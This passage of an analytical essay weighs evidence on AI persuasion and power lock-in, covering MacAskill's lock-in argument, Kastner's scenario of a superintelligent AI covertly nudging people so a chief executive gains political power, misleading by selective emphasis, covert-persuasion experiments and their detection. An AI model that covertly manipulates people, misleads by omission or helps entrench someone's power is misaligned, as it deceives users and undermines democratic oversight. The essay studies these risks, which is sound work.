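MacAskill argues that the process could begin with much weaker control. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The arithmetic is the same as for the spread factor. If each secure year, including those gained later, adds half a year, an initial 10 years becomes 20 in total. The total has no limit once each year adds at least one more, and in MacAskill's example each adds two.

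Few arrangements have survived history's upheavals, which is a reason to doubt that future ones will last. MacAskill replies that much of the upheaval came from deaths, rebellions, rival countries and new technology, all of which advanced AI might let a ruler control. This is possible, but it assumes AI systems far beyond present ones and a ruler with few serious rivals. He also suggests that the American founders may have achieved something similar, since some of their values have lasted 250 years through the Constitution. The example shows that a document can preserve values long after its authors die, though most constitutions have not lasted nearly as long.

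An agent that is off can't use one period of power to secure the next. Lock-in would require someone or something else to maintain it, such as a government the agent helped into office or another AI system it helped install. The remaining risk depends on whether those it helped can keep power without it.

### The case for much stronger persuaders

Several writers expect future AI to be far more persuasive than the systems measured today. Alex Kastner, a contributor to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario in which a company's chief executive gradually gains political power through a superintelligent AI's persuasion. In the scenario, one system nudges people all over the internet, tailoring each nudge to its target's emotional triggers. An experiment that tests one conversation at a time can't measure the effect of that kind of coordination.

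Kastner doesn't think the AI would need to be superhuman at politics. It might be enough to match the best human politicians while knowing what every important person wants and influencing them all in a coordinated way. The chief executive also starts with wealth and prestige. The scenario therefore depends partly on a few influential people, and for them the five-director calculation is a better guide than the million-user one.

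*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that people may come to rely on AI for information and for help thinking about it. An AI could then mislead them without lying, by emphasising some evidence and leaving out the rest. Asking a second AI for the opposing case might not help, because the second may not be able to notice what the first omitted.

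Beth Barnes makes a more cautious argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Barnes found no clear examples of easy large-scale persuasion, and expects people to be hard to sway in short encounters with strangers they don't trust. But friends and partners probably influence people much more, and the main obstacle to using such influence widely is the time it takes. An AI companion has unlimited time. If people spend hours a day with one, it could affect their opinions a great deal without being any more eloquent than a friend.

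Some evidence supports these expectations. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute reports that larger models are more persuasive, and that extra training can make small, freely available models as persuasive as the leading ones. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people, in which participants sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. This suggests that people can spend more time with an AI without finding it more pleasant, but it doesn't show that the participants' opinions changed.

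### The case for small effects

Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news, thinks AI is unlikely to significantly shape election results in the near future. Velez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about covert persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues describe several of the same limits, although they measured the largest effects.

Attention is the most important limit, and even a superb persuader must first get onto the platforms people use. Bengio and colleagues note that distributing content often costs more than producing it, so cheaper text may reduce only the smaller expense. In the covert experiment, even the people whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities for persuasion had fewer than two persuasive conversations each in eight weeks. They had more than twice as many as the people with the fewest opportunities, but their opinions shifted no more.

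Blunter persuasion is also easier to notice. Participants rated the open persuader 1.55 standard deviations more likely than an ordinary chatbot to be trying to persuade them, compared with 0.13 for the covert one. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect a covert campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions, since the persuasion has to appear in its answers. But detection won't necessarily protect people who keep using the chatbot, because experiments have found that labelling a message as AI-generated does little to reduce its effect.

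Rival persuaders also limit an agent's influence. If an equally strong agent argues the opposite case to 80% of the same people, the two efforts roughly cancel for everyone who hears both, and the 29,400 falls to about 5,900. Kastner's single coordinated system would avoid this limit if it also controlled the rival persuaders. A less extreme form of that control is already possible. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if opposing campaigns use models from the same few companies, those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for.

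Sceptics can also point out that persuasiveness grows slowly with scale. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. At that rate, doubling a 13-point effect would take about seven such increases, or more than ten million times as much computation. Better training methods could raise persuasiveness much faster, so the estimate is a weak basis for predicting a ceiling. It does suggest that larger models alone won't soon produce the persuader in Kastner's scenario.

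In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon is most concerned about a steady erosion of trust in institutions, which the vote totals don't measure. People who trust the news less because they can't tell what is real may not switch sides in an election, so the formula would count them as unchanged.

### Measurements that could settle the disagreement

The disagreement is partly about timing. Simon is writing about the next few elections and Kastner about a system far more capable than any today, so both could be right. For existing chatbots and large audiences, the evidence favours the sceptics. It is much less informative about an agent that spends months advising a handful of powerful people, because nobody has tested this.

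The two sides expect different values for the terms in the formula. For 250,000 people in a million to remain changed ten months later, with no further spread, m × d × r would have to reach 0.25, more than eight times the figure for the open conversation. This would happen if, for example, everyone heard the argument, half changed sides and half of those stayed changed. On Kastner's view, a future system could plausibly achieve this, whereas the sceptics expect limited attention and rival arguments to prevent it.

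Researchers could track the immediate effect by testing each new generation of models on the same issues. To measure R, they could randomly assign people to a persuasive or neutral conversation with an AI and then survey their friends, who never spoke to it. They could also test rival persuaders by giving each participant two opposing agents and varying whether the same company controlled both.

The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of a long relationship with an AI. Velez and colleagues found no build-up over eight weeks, but a few brief mentions of basic income are very different from nightly conversations with an assistant. A better test would recruit people who already talk to an AI daily, give some of them a version that openly argues for a position, and continue for several months. It would then switch that version off and survey its users for another year, because opinions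 sustained by daily conversation may fade quickly once it stops.
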